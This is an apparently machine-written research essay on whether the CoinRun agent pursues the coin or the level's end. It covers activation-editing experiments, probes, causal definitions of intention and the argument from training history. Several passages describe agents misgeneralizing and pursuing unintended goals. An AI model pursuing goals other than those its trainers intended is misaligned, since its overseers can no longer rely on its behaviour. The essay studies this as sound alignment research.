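A large value would show that the policy depends on the feature, but not that the agent is trying to reach the coin. The feature might trigger the jump that usually finishes a level, in which case the agent would jump early and carry on to the right. If the feature represents a target, the agent should drop to a lower platform for one coin, climb for another and turn back for a third. So the experimenter has to let the agent keep playing after the edit and see where it goes. *Interpretability in Action*, a 2024 study of an agent that plays Minecraft, describes an earlier experiment that shows why. Removing one component clearly shifted the agent's scores for attacking but did not affect whether it completed its task.

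If the agent started collecting moved coins, that would be the best evidence yet for the coin view. It would mean that the connection from coins to movement was there all along, but coins in strange places had failed to activate it. Bush and colleagues tried something similar in Sokoban. They built levels that the agent normally plays badly and tested whether editing its plan could make it play them well. If the CoinRun agent kept running past the coin no matter how strongly the experimenter activated the coin detector, the detector would seem to have no role in steering.

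*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many methods of editing a network push it into states it doesn't reach naturally, so its response to an edit may reveal little about how it normally works. Keeping the edited feature at its usual strength would help, but a strong coin signal in the middle of a level would still be new to the default agent.

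Nobody appears to have published this experiment, or any other edit of a coin feature in CoinRun. *Understanding RL Vision* made its agent blind only to saws and left-moving enemies. The nearest thing to a follow-up is *Saliency as causality*, an unfinished online draft about a CoinRun agent with memory. Its researchers replaced the network's internal signal for a saw with its signal for a box, which is safe to land on, and the agent jumped onto saws much more often. They did something similar with chasms, and more of the agents' jumps ended in a fall. The draft has no statistics yet for either result.

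More recent work on CoinRun has mostly observed networks without editing them. Pandev (2025), in *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, compared five agents using maps of which parts of the screen influenced them. One agent's maps came to highlight platform edges and collectible objects. But the agents trained on only 10 levels, all with ordinary coin placement, so these maps can't show whether the agent was interested in the coin or in the place where it always appeared.

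### What the same kind of edit did in a maze

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) reports the missing experiment on a close relative of the default agent, a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in mazes. In training, the cheese was always somewhere in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes towards the corner.

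The researchers looked at about 5,000 mazes in which the agent had to choose between the two. It reached the cheese in 71.4 percent of them. Three measures of distance predicted its choice 82.4 percent of the time. The agent was more likely to go for cheese that was close in a straight line, even after controlling for path length. The researchers concluded that the network pursues several goals, depending on the situation.

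They found 11 channels, out of 128 about halfway through the network, whose activity tracked the position of the cheese. To test whether the policy used these channels, they replaced the channels' activations with those from another maze. When the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, the agent's most likely move at the decision point changed in 40 percent of cases. When it was in the same place, the move changed in only 11 percent. So the channels influence the policy mainly through the position of the cheese.

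Researchers could also redirect a maze-solving agent by changing one activation out of 32,768. The agent often ignored the real cheese and went to the place in the maze that corresponded to the edited activation. This is good evidence that the activation represents a target and doesn't just trigger particular moves, because getting there takes different moves in different mazes. But the edit worked less well for places far from the route to the corner. Moving the real cheese also had a stronger effect than editing all 11 cheese-tracking channels, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese.

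The researchers recorded how the network's activations differed with and without cheese in the maze. Subtracting this difference made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. If they had tried only the addition, they might have concluded that the policy didn't use information about the cheese. A failed attempt to make the default CoinRun agent chase coins would be similarly hard to interpret unless the experimenter had tried several kinds of edit.

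In the game Heist, *how does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* found that setting activations to zero in parts of the maze reliably sent the agent to a different key. When the experimenter shuffled the keys, the agent avoided the edited areas whatever was in them, so the edit had changed where the agent was willing to go, not which key it was after. In CoinRun, the experimenter should therefore also try the edit at places with no coin, to check whether the agent is chasing coins or going wherever the activations are high.

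The maze results show that a network of this type can have an internal target that steers it, but they don't make it likely that the default CoinRun agent has one for coins. The position of the cheese varied a little in training, and the maze agent went for the cheese in most of the mazes where it had a choice. Mini and colleagues were looking for the cause of a behaviour they had already seen. The default CoinRun agent shows almost no attraction to coins, so there is little such behaviour to explain.

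### Combining behaviour with probes

An agent that misses coins because it doesn't detect them looks much like one that doesn't want them. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tackled a similar problem in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* by combining behavioural tests with probes. They tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, on reaching a goal square on a text map.

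The behavioural tests compared the agent's moves with the best possible ones. The agent did worse on larger and more cluttered maps, but about as well when the researchers mirrored or rotated a map or swapped the start and the goal. It was also drawn to useless objects. When a map contained a key but no door, it picked up the key in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its mistaken moves were towards the key.

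The researchers then trained probes to reconstruct the map from the model's activations. The reconstructions were blurry, but on average they put the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions. Of the moves that were wrong on the real map, 57.9 percent were right on the reconstructed one. Arghal and colleagues take this to mean that many failures came from an inaccurate internal map rather than a lack of interest in the goal.

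The CoinRun debate needs this kind of distinction, but the figure is less impressive than it looks. In an open grid, two of the four possible moves are often equally good, so a wrong move will often be right on some other map by luck. In the most maze-like grids, where there is usually one good move, the share of wrong moves that were right on the reconstructed map fell to 37.4 percent, and guessing would give about 25 percent. The real map also predicted the agent's moves slightly better than the reconstructed map did, at about 87 percent against 82.5 percent. The researchers suggest that this is because they had to pick a single position for each object from a blurred reconstruction.

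They also tried to show that the model *uses* its internal map, by replacing activations with ones from a map where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. This changed the model's choices only when they replaced activations in all layers at once, and only at certain places in the text. They leave open whether the map causes the model's choices. Since the prompt told the model which square to reach, they could use the probes to check whether its moves fitted that goal, but didn't need them to discover what the goal was.

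The default CoinRun agent's goal is unknown, but a probe could help by showing whether the network registers a moved coin that the agent runs past. If the coin's position is easy to read from the later layers, which are closest to the actions, a failure to detect the coin becomes a less likely explanation for the agent's behaviour. If the position is readable only from the early layers, the network may be discarding that information before it chooses an action. The experimenter would have to train the probe on pictures of moved coins, because a probe trained on ordinary levels could learn to find the end wall instead. Even then, the probe might learn to recognise coins from details the agent never uses, so the experimenter would still have to edit whatever the probe found in the network and check whether the agent changed course.

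## What a causal definition of intention says about the agent

An experimenter can change the game instead of editing the network and see whether the agent changes course. Ward and colleagues based a definition of intention on this idea and applied it to CoinRun. They concluded that the default agent did not intend to get the coin. They may be right, but the published experiments didn't include the test their definition requires.

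Researchers haven't agreed on a formal definition of intention. Cano Córdoba reports that a textbook on multi-agent systems calls trying to find one "the road to hell". Older frameworks usually treat intention as a basic concept, which makes them hard to apply to a network that learned by trial and error. The definition by Ward and colleagues avoids this problem, and others have adopted it. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026), for example, uses it to distinguish deceiving someone from misleading them by accident.

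### The causal model

Ward and colleagues describe a choice with a structural causal influence model, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. A decision variable stands for what the agent chooses, a utility variable measures how good the result is for the agent, and chance variables cover everything else. The choice can be an entire policy, so one decision can represent a whole run through a level.

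Every variable except the decision has a rule that calculates its value from its direct causes and a random input. A setting is a complete list of the random inputs. In CoinRun, a setting would include the seed that generates the level and the random draws that pick the agent's actions. The setting and the policy together determine everything that happens.

An intervention replaces the rule for one variable and leaves the others unchanged. For instance, it could make the character touch the coin whatever the agent does, while the saws and enemies behave as usual.

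The model can describe the world as it is or as the agent believes it to be, and intention depends on the agent's beliefs. In an old philosophical example, Louis sets out to kill his uncle. On the way he gets so nervous that he loses control of his car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis didn't intend to kill the pedestrian, because he didn't know who it was.

### The test for intention

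In the simplest form of the test, an agent intends an outcome if another action would be just as good for the agent were that action certain to bring about the same outcome. For example, Alice waters her plants. If they were going to grow anyway, she would be just as happy not to water them, so she waters them intending to make them grow.

The full definition compares the agent's policy $\pi$ with an alternative $\hat{\pi}$ that it could have followed. The agent intends the outcomes of a set of variables $Y$ if

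$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum U\right] \le \mathbb{E}_{\hat{\pi}}\left[\sum U_{Y_{\pi|W}}\right]$$

and if $Y$ and $W$ are no larger than they need to be. The left side is the utility that the agent expects from $\pi$. The right side is what it would expect from $\hat{\pi}$ if the variables in $Y$ came out as they would have under $\pi$, in the settings $W$. When the right side is at least as large, fixing $Y$ leaves the agent with no reason to prefer $\pi$. Bringing about those outcomes was therefore its reason for choosing $\pi$ over $\hat{\pi}$.

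$Y$ can contain several outcomes because an agent can have several reasons for acting. In another example from Ward and colleagues, Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction, and none of these reasons would be enough alone. She also gets the charity's newsletter. Adding the newsletter to $Y$ would still satisfy the inequality, but the definition excludes it because the inequality already holds without it.

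The same rule applies to settings. A spy sends signals to lure submarines into a minefield. If one submarine misses the signal and sails into the minefield by chance, the spy didn't intentionally cause that, because it would have happened without the signal.

The inequality adapts one from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*. They used theirs to identify which variables an agent intends to affect, then counted a value as intended only if it was the best one possible. Ward and colleagues object with the example of a recommender system that scores points when a user watches, and scores most when the user falls asleep with the app running. On the older definition, the system intends the user to fall asleep, which it can't influence, and doesn't intend the ordinary watching that it does cause. The new definition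 avoids this by fixing outcomes only in particular settings, so an agent can intentionally cause only what its decision actually causes, according to its own model of the world.

### A coin-seeker and an end-seeker

Take an ordinary level and suppose that the agent can either run or stay where it is. Running costs 1, and the outcome that the agent prizes is worth 10. (CoinRun itself has no cost for running, which will matter later.)

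Let $D$ be 1 if the agent runs, $E$ be 1 if the character reaches the end, and $C$ be 1 if it touches the coin. Running takes the character to the end, and being at the end brings it into contact with the coin, so $E = D$ and $C = E$. The utilities are

$$U_{\text{coin-seeker}} = 10C - D, \qquad U_{\text{end-seeker}} = 10E - D$$

Both agents get 9 by running and 0 by staying, so both run. The table also shows what each agent would get by staying if the coin or the end of the level were guaranteed, and it includes a third agent that values both.

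| Agent | Runs | Stays | Stays, coin guaranteed | Stays, end guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin-seeker | 9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| End-seeker | 9 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Prizes both | 19 | 0 | 10 | 20 |

If the coin were guaranteed, the coin-seeker would do better by staying put, so it intends to get the coin. It would also do better by staying put if something were sure to carry the character to the end of the level, because the coin is there and the agent would get its reward of 10 without running. The coin-seeker therefore also intends to reach the end, as a means of getting the coin.

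English criminal law treats means in the same way. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, cites the case of a man who bribed a mayor to expose corruption. The court found that he had nonetheless intended to corrupt a public official.

If reaching the end were guaranteed, staying put would be worth 10 to the end-seeker, so it intends to reach the end. If only the coin were guaranteed, staying put would be worth nothing and the agent would still run, so getting the coin is a side effect.

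So on an ordinary level, both agents intend to reach the end, but only one intends to get the coin. Evidence that the default agent intended to reach the end on its training levels therefore doesn't count against the coin view. To tell the two agents apart, an experimenter has to see what each does when it is guaranteed to get the coin.

The third agent shows a weakness in the definition. It values the coin as much as the end of the level, yet it would still run if the coin were guaranteed, because running is worth 19 and staying only 10. Guaranteeing the end alone would make it stay, so the pair of coin and end isn't a minimal set. The definition therefore implies that this agent doesn't intend to get the coin.

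Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner found this problem in an example with the same numbers. A student studies to get good grades, which also lead to a job. She wants both, but the definition implies that she doesn't intend to get the job. They fix this by adding a variable for the sense of accomplishment that good grades bring, which separates grades as a means from what she values in them. Ward and colleagues keep the rule about minimal sets, so their definition needs the same fix. Without it, an agent that fails the test for the coin might still want the coin for its own sake.

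### How the choice of model changes the answer

The answer depends on which events have separate variables in the causal model. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a loop of track, where it will hit one person and stop. If "the trolley hits the person" and "the person dies" are separate variables, whoever diverts the trolley intends the collision but not the death. If the model has a variable only for the death, they intend the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think the second model is appropriate for someone who can't imagine the collision without the death.

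In CoinRun, one could likewise merge the coin and the end into a single variable, "gets to the coin at the end". The coin-seeker and the end-seeker would then intend the same thing. The default agent's network may partly blend the coin with the wall beside it. If it represents only the combination, a model with separate variables for the coin and the end isn't a model of the agent's own view. It would then be a mistake to ask which of the two the agent intended, at least for the levels it trained on.

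What an agent intends also depends on the alternative policies considered. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a man who takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He intends both to earn the money and to impress her if the alternative is not working, but only to impress her if the alternative is another job at the same pay. Similarly, a coin-seeker intends to reach the end if the alternative is to stay at the start. If the alternative is to run to the end and stop just short of the coin, it intends only to touch the coin, since both policies would get it to the end.

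### Inferring intention from behaviour

Nobody can look up the default agent's utility function, so an observer can't calculate either side of the inequality. Ward and colleagues therefore offer a second definition that uses only behaviour. It relies on a *policy oracle* $\Gamma$, a function that gives the policy a system would follow after any intervention on the model $\mathcal{M}$. The system intends the outcomes if fixing them changes its policy,

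$$\Gamma(\mathcal{M}) \neq \Gamma(\mathcal{M}_{Y_{\pi|W}})$$

again with $Y$ and $W$ no larger than necessary.

Ward and colleagues accept that a very broad range of systems could meet this definition. A thermostat arguably does, because it switches off the heating if something else keeps the room warm. They consider the definition more appropriate the more closely a system resembles a rational agent, and they prove that the two definitions agree under two conditions:

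- The system is *robustly optimal*, which means that it maximises expected utility after every possible intervention.
- It follows $\pi$ instead of $\hat{\pi}$ only if $\pi$ is strictly better.

To prove this, suppose that fixing $Y$ at the values it has under $\pi$ makes an optimal system switch from $\pi$ to $\hat{\pi}$. Fixing $Y$ this way doesn't change what $\pi$ is worth. Since the system switched, $\hat{\pi}$ must now be worth at least as much as $\pi$ was, which is the inequality in the first definition.

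For the other direction, suppose the inequality holds. If $\hat{\pi}$ is now strictly better than $\pi$, an optimal system will change its policy. If the two are equally good, an optimal system could follow either, so the second condition is needed to make it switch.

### The conclusion about CoinRun

Ward and colleagues apply the behavioural definition to both kinds of CoinRun agent. They write that the default agent carried on to the end of the level when the experimenters put the coin directly in front of it. It didn't adapt when the coin was guaranteed, so it hadn't intended to get the coin. The varied-coin agent stopped heading for the end when the coin was in front of it, so it had intended to get the coin.

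They add that in theory one should check every minimal set of outcomes that includes the coin, which isn't feasible. They say the result still shows that the coin alone wasn't a sufficient reason for the default agent to run to the end. This weaker claim would also be true of the agent in the table that values both outcomes.

### Moving a coin and guaranteeing it

Placing the coin at random, as in the published experiments, doesn't guarantee that the agent gets it. The agent often had to jump or turn aside to reach the coin, so whether it touched the coin still depended on what it did. A coin-seeking agent should go and fetch a moved coin, but it would have no need to do anything if it were certain to get the coin. The default agent's failure to fetch moved coins is evidence about its aims, but it doesn't show what the agent would do if it already had the coin.

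Putting the coin directly in front of the character would come closer to guaranteeing that the agent gets it. But unless an agent that runs right happened to jump over the coin, it would touch it almost at once, ending the game before it could carry on to the end of the level. A varied-coin agent's stopping at a coin also proves little, because touching the coin ends the level. Better evidence about that agent is that it goes to coins in many different places.

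A proper test would therefore have to let the game continue after the character touches the coin, and show the agent that the coin is guaranteed. The trained network receives only a picture, so crediting it with 10 points at the start wouldn't change its input, and even a perfect coin-seeker would run as usual. Letting the character touch a coin on the first step wouldn't help either. The coin would disappear, and an agent without memory would see a level with no coin in view, which is how most training levels begin. The agents that Shah and colleagues trained did have memory, but the game had always ended at the coin, so they had no reason to learn to remember touching one.

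This is easier with language models, because the experimenter can tell them things. Ward and colleagues told GPT-4 that the user might be having a heart attack and wanted to know whether to chew aspirin. GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help. When the message added that an ambulance was already on the way, the model recommended the aspirin. They take this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended to get the user to seek help.

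Another of their examples shows how the test can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Taken literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 intended the user to learn how to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that the added sentence may have made GPT-4 recognise what the instructions were for, or may have changed how it weighed being helpful against being harmless. Any new signal in CoinRun's picture could cause a similar problem. An icon meaning "coin already collected" might disrupt the network's behaviour, and the experimenter could mistake that disruption for a change of plan.

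It is also unclear what counts as a change of policy. Strictly speaking, neither the default agent nor the varied-coin agent changes its policy after training. For language models, Ward and colleagues avoid this problem by counting a difference in the meaning of the output as a change. The natural equivalent in CoinRun is a change in where the agent goes, since its key presses differ from level to level anyway.

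One could instead retrain the network after each intervention. If it were rewarded whatever it did, training would not teach it to run, so the coin would count as intended. But this would test the training process as well as the finished agent, and people disagree about whether training history should matter. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* goes further and assesses intent at the level of design, by the outcome an algorithm's structure is there to produce. By that standard the coin was surely intended, but this seems to describe the designers' intention more than the agent's.

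### Why the theorem doesn't help

The theorem can't make up for these gaps, because the default agent isn't robustly optimal. It jumps against the end wall for no benefit, and changing the contrast of its picture ruins its play. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that systems like this may not fit their definition of an agent exactly, but think the behavioural test is still useful in practice.

The paper's two conclusions about CoinRun depend on different halves of the theorem. The paper infers that the varied-coin agent has an intention because its behaviour changes, an inference that requires only that the agent be optimal. It infers that the default agent lacks an intention because its behaviour doesn't change. This inference also requires the theorem's second condition, which CoinRun gives no reason to expect to hold.

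In the worked example, a coin-seeker with a guaranteed coin stays put to save the cost of running. The real game has no such cost. Dying matters only because it loses the coin, and a guaranteed coin can't be lost. Running and staying would then be equally good:

$$U(\text{run}) = U(\text{stay}) = 10$$

By the subjective definition, this agent intends to get the coin, because staying put is just as good as running once the coin is certain. But it could also keep running forever without losing anything, and a network that had always run to the right in training probably would keep running. So if a default agent kept running after the experimenter had guaranteed the coin, this would not show that it had never wanted the coin.

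A further complication, which Ward and colleagues note, is that the observer's causal model has to match the agent's. A default agent that wanted coins but didn't recognise them away from the end of a level would be in Louis's position. The experimenter would have moved the coin in the world but not in the agent's model of the world.

These objections weaken the argument for the conclusion more than the conclusion itself. The default agent scored about the same whether or not it could see the coin, which is still good evidence that it wasn't steering towards coins it could see. The causal definition explains what it would mean for the agent to intend the coin, but so far it hasn't added independent evidence that the agent didn't intend it.

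A fairer test would need a new agent. The experimenter could penalise each move slightly, let the game continue after the agent gets the coin, and show a light in the corner of the picture from then on. In training, the coin would still always lie at the end, so the agent would learn to stop where the light was on and the wall was in view. The experimenter could then start a level with the light already on. If the agent stayed put, it would be responding to having the coin; if it ran to the end, it would have some other aim. The reverse test would start the agent at the end wall, with no coin there and the light off. A sceptic could still say that the agent had only learned to stand still when the light was on. Nobody seems to have run this experiment, and its result would apply to the default agent only by analogy.

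### Applying the test to the end of the level

Ward and colleagues don't test whether the default agent intended to reach the end, and no other published work seems to have used their definition to test this. But one can infer the likely result from an experiment that Langosco and colleagues had already run.

Once the character reaches the end wall, the outcome "reaches the end" is guaranteed, because nothing the agent does later can undo it. An agent that was running to get there would then have no reason to continue. Yet when the default agent could pass through the wall, it kept running every time. By the reasoning Ward and colleagues apply to the coin, the agent hadn't intended to reach the end, because it didn't change course once that outcome was guaranteed.

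This result makes it hard to use the test to support the view that the agent aims at the end of the level. If the agent's failure to adapt shows that it didn't intend to get the coin, its failure to stop at the wall should show that it didn't intend to reach the end. It would then either aim to keep moving right or have no intentions at all.

But the same objections apply here. An agent seeking the end would have lost nothing by running on past the wall, and the agent had no memory of reaching the end. One objection is weaker in this case, because the agent could see the wall as it arrived, whereas it could not have seen a point credited for a coin. The test is therefore somewhat fairer for the end than for the coin, but it still cannot rule out that the agent was trying to reach the end.

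One could extend the test to moving right. Suppose the ground carried the character to the right at full speed whatever the agent did. An agent that aimed to get further right would not need to press right, while one that followed the rule "press right" would keep doing so. But the first agent might keep pressing right too, unless doing so carried a penalty.

### Whether the agent foresaw the coin

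Even if the coin was only a side effect, the agent might have foreseen it. The law sometimes treats foreseen side effects almost as seriously as intended ones. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (Ashton, 2021) describes a plane's owner who puts a bomb on board to collect the insurance. The owner doesn't aim to kill the passengers but knows that they will almost certainly die if the bomb explodes. Cases like this are covered by oblique intent, also called indirect intent.

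In Ashton's definition, an agent that runs in order to reach the end obliquely intends to touch the coin if either of these probabilities is above some threshold $\theta$:

$$P(\text{coin} \mid \text{run}) > \theta \qquad \text{or} \qquad P(\text{coin} \mid \text{run and reach the end}) > \theta$$

The second condition covers plans that will probably fail. Even if the bomb has only a 1.5 percent chance of exploding, the owner obliquely intends the passengers' deaths, because they will die if the plan succeeds.

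On an ordinary CoinRun level, the second probability is practically 1, since the coin is at the end. When the experimenters move the coin, the second probability falls almost to zero, because an agent that touches the coin on the way never reaches the end. The first probability is then only about 0.59, judging by the agent that Armstrong and colleagues trained. If oblique intention depended on these frequencies, the end-seeker would obliquely intend the coin in training but not on a typical moved-coin level.

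However, the probabilities in the definition are the agent's own. English courts once used an objective test for foresight, based on what a reasonable person would have expected, but soon went back to asking what the accused actually foresaw. Ashton points out that foresight might be easier to establish for an algorithm than for a person, because investigators can look inside the algorithm. But he notes that a model-free agent may not explicitly predict the results of its actions.

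The default agent's network makes one explicit prediction, the critic's estimate. Since only the coin brings a reward, this estimate is close to the first probability in Ashton's definition. A high estimate near the end of an ordinary level would mean that the network predicted that the agent would get the coin.

But the critic may not connect the reward with the coin, since a visible coin made no discernible difference to its estimate in the test by Langosco and colleagues. If it doesn't connect them, it predicted that reaching the end would bring a reward but not that the character would touch a coin.

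It is also doubtful that the critic's estimate is a belief of the *agent*. In the account by Ward and colleagues, beliefs matter because the agent uses them to choose actions. The critic doesn't choose actions, and the actor ran on through the passable wall even though the estimate was highest beside it. A person who expected to be paid for standing in one spot, and who wanted the money, would stop there.

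Ashton and Franklin would give the estimate more weight, since they propose using a fall in value as a sign of disappointment. One could also argue that the critic and the actor belong to one system, since they share most of their layers, and that people also fail to act on some of their expectations. But people's expectations usually affect what they do, whereas the critic's estimate has no effect on what the agent does after training. To show that the agent itself foresaw the coin, researchers would have to find a prediction of touching it in the layers that the actor uses, then show that changing this prediction changes how the agent plays.

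## Whether training history decides between the coin and the end

The default agent was rewarded only for touching a coin. Training strengthened the habits that led to coins and weakened the rest, so in one sense the running is *for* getting coins. If that also settles what the agent intends, nobody needs to find a plan in the network or test the agent with a guaranteed coin. On that view, an agent that runs past a moved coin is malfunctioning, but its running still has the function of getting coins, just as a failing heart still has the function of pumping blood.

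Philosophers have developed this idea for animals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes theories on which the content of a mental state depends partly on functions. Defenders of these theories usually take a thing's function to be whatever natural selection, or a similar process, selected it for. *Learning and Selection Processes* discusses such functions in animal learning as well as in evolution. Very roughly, a trait has the function of producing some effect if earlier instances produced it, a selection process favoured them, and this helps explain why the trait exists today. The default agent's running fits that description, because earlier versions of the network ran right and touched coins, PPO made running right more probable, and that is part of why the finished network runs right.

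Butlin, in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that reinforcement learning is the kind of process that gives rise to goals, because it is sensitive to what a system's outputs lead to later. He argues that supervised learning, which trains a system on examples with the right answers attached, is not. This gives us more reason to attribute goals to the default agent than to a spam filter. But training can give an agent goals without giving it the goal that was rewarded. Ashton and Franklin ignore this distinction when they treat the reward as what the agent wants.

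People are a counterexample to the idea that selection history fixes intentions. Langosco and colleagues point out that evolution selects for genetic fitness, yet people tend to care more about things like food and love than about having as many descendants as possible. If selection history fixed intentions, anyone eating dinner would intend to have more descendants. The function of an appetite can differ from the intention of the person who has it, and the same could be true of the agent's running.

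### What reward does to a network

The argument may be appealing partly because the word "reward" suggests a treat that the agent receives and works for. The forum post *Models Don’t “Get Reward”* points out that in ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward only determines how the training program changes the network, and the agent never receives it. The post compares this to asking 100 dogs to sit and breeding only from those that do, which eventually produces a dog that sits on command without any dog having been given a treat.

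On this account, the CoinRun result is much less puzzling. Rewarding coins selects equally for networks that move towards the coin and networks that always move right, since both reach it. *Reward is not the optimization target* similarly argues that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent" and doesn't describe what the agent values.

The breeding comparison is imperfect. A commenter on *Models Don’t “Get Reward”* warned against thinking of training as picking a model from all those that score well. PPO changes one network in many small steps, so what the network learns first can affect what it learns later. Training may therefore be much more likely to produce one policy than another that would earn the same reward.

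Other agents have ended up pursuing things that training never rewarded. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to open chests in a maze, rewarding it for each chest but not for collecting the keys that open them. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless. Judging by the history of rewards, we would conclude that this agent was after chests, but from its behaviour it seems more likely that it had come to value the keys themselves.

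Showing an agent its reward doesn't necessarily help either. In a 3D game that Shah and colleagues describe, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and in training it could follow an expert bot that knew the order. When they replaced the expert with a bot that always went the wrong way, the agent kept following the bot, even though it could see that it kept getting negative rewards.

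### The frog and the coin

The defender of the argument from history can reply that running right merely accompanied the behavior that training selected for. This reply uses the philosopher Elliott Sober's distinction between selection *for* a property and selection *of* whatever comes with it. Suppose a sieve lets only small balls through, and all the small balls happen to be green. The sieve selects green balls, but it selects them for being small. Similarly, training selected policies that went to the end of the level, but it selected them for touching coins, since the reward would have moved with the coin if the coin had been somewhere else.

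Philosophers have tried the same reply to a well-known problem about frogs. A frog snaps at flies, but also at other small, dark, moving things, such as pellets. The brain state that triggers the snap could mean "fly", "food" or "small dark moving thing", and in the frog's usual surroundings these nearly always occur together. Critics say theories based on selection can't establish which of these it means. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* calls this the indeterminacy problem, which a theory has if it allows several contents where science and common sense allow only one.

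The usual answer is that evolution selected frogs *for* catching food, and that responding to pellets is a mistake. Artiga (2011), in *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction*, reports that Goode and Griffiths seriously challenged this answer. The difficulty is that the frog got its food *by* responding to small dark things, so the response isn't a mere accompaniment like the green of the balls. Evolution favoured the response because of its effects, and one could fairly say that it selected for both responding to small dark things and catching food.

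The default agent is in the same position. Training strengthened running right because that was how the agent got the coin. So even if the function of running right is to get coins, it doesn't follow that the network picks out coins and steers by them.

In another example, the training history may not settle what the agent was rewarded for. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then had it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time. Whether that was a mistake depends on whether the reward was for yellow things or for lines, and in training it was for both. Langosco and colleagues say only that the agent misgeneralized if it was meant to collect lines, and that condition concerns what the designers wanted. The coin is a slightly better case for the defender because the game's code specifies a coin, though the network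 never had access to the code.

One could also accept that the training history does not settle what the agent aims at. Bergman suggested in earlier work that a theory of this kind can tolerate some indeterminacy, and Bergman (2024) considers how much. On this view, the default agent would aim at "the coin at the end" on training levels, and there would be no further fact about whether it was after the coin or the end.

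### Two rewards and one training run

CoinRun's training levels leave the two goals even less distinguishable than flies and food are for a frog. Let "the end" mean the spot beside the final wall where the coin always lies. A reward for reaching that spot would arrive at exactly the same moment as the reward for touching the coin, so on every training level and for every policy, good or bad,

$$\sum_t \gamma^t r^{\text{coin}}_t = \sum_t \gamma^t r^{\text{end}}_t$$

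The rewards match at every step, so the critic's errors, the advantages and the updates to the network would match too.

If the researchers had rewarded reaching the end instead of getting the coin, and had used the same random seed, they would have got a network with exactly the same weights. According to the argument from history, the original network intends to get the coin and this one intends to reach the end. Yet the two would act the same way on every moved-coin level, respond the same way to any edit of their activations and give the same result on a guaranteed-outcome test.

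A defender could still accept this, since two identical objects can have different functions. One lump of iron may be a doorstop and another a paperweight. But an intention is supposed to help explain what an agent does, and a difference between the twins' intentions would explain nothing about their behaviour.

A similar problem arises for anyone who tries to infer an agent's goal by watching it. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied an observer who knows how an environment works, sees an agent act optimally in it and tries to infer the agent's reward function. They distinguish two reasons why the observer can't pin it down:

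- *Representational unidentifiability* arises because some reward functions lead to the same behaviour everywhere. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number or adding the same amount to each changes nothing, just as it makes no difference whether someone counts in dollars or cents. They also put the constant reward function here. An agent that is indifferent to everything may do anything at all, so no behaviour can rule it out.
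- *Experimental unidentifiability* arises because the observer hasn't seen enough situations. Two reward functions that really are different may recommend the same behaviour in the environment observed so far.

More observation can't remove the first kind, but it can remove the second. Each environment leaves the observer with a set of reward functions under which the agent's behaviour is optimal, and only those in every set survive:

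$$K(\mathcal{E}) = K(E_1, \pi_1) \cap K(E_2, \pi_2) \cap \dots$$

A psychologist who can't tell from one maze what a mouse wants can build another in which the candidate goals lead to different routes. Amin and Singh prove that a fairly small number of experiments is enough if the observer can choose any environment with the same states and actions. The number grows only with the logarithm of the size of the problem.

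Langosco and colleagues note that the ambiguity between the coin and the end on training levels is experimental. Moving the coin or making the wall passable is the kind of experiment that should resolve it. The constant reward function is perhaps a mathematical version of the sceptic's view that the agent doesn't want anything. Amin and Singh don't try to rule it out, and they count a method as successful if it works for every agent that isn't indifferent.

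Their result assumes that the agent acts optimally in each new environment and that it had a definite reward function before the experiment. The default agent may not meet these assumptions. Its weights are frozen, so it does whatever they produce in a new environment, whether or not that is optimal. The mouse presumably had a preference before the experiment. But nothing in CoinRun's training depended on how the network would treat a coin away from the end of the level, so its behaviour there might be a by-product of how it learned other things rather than the result of an existing preference.

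### Moving a few coins in training

Researchers can also change the training history, as they did in the varied-coin experiments. Langosco and colleagues found that moving the coin in 2 percent of training levels sharply reduced the failure, and moving it in more levels reduced the failure further. Shah and colleagues only had to spread the coins over the last fifth of the level.

The 2 percent result is surprising when one works out how little the agent stood to gain. Suppose that an agent that ignores coins still bumps into about 59 percent of the moved ones, as the standard agent of Armstrong and colleagues did. Its average score then falls short of a perfect one by at most

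$$0.02 \times (1 - 0.59) \approx 0.008$$

or less than 1 percent because of the moved coins. Training could easily have settled for that.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* states this worry as a theorem. It calls a level "distinguishing" if an agent could pursue the wrong goal perfectly there and still do badly on the right one. If returns run from 0 to 1, and a share $\alpha$ of the training levels are distinguishing, an agent that pursues the wrong goal loses at most $\alpha$ on average. So if $\alpha$ is no larger than $\varepsilon$, training that can stop at any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best can stop at one that pursues the wrong goal. The theorem doesn't model which policies are easier for the network to learn, so it shows only that this outcome is possible.

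The paper's remedy is to train on the levels where the agent has the most to regret. The regret of a policy $\pi$ on a level $\theta$ is how far it falls short of the best possible score there:

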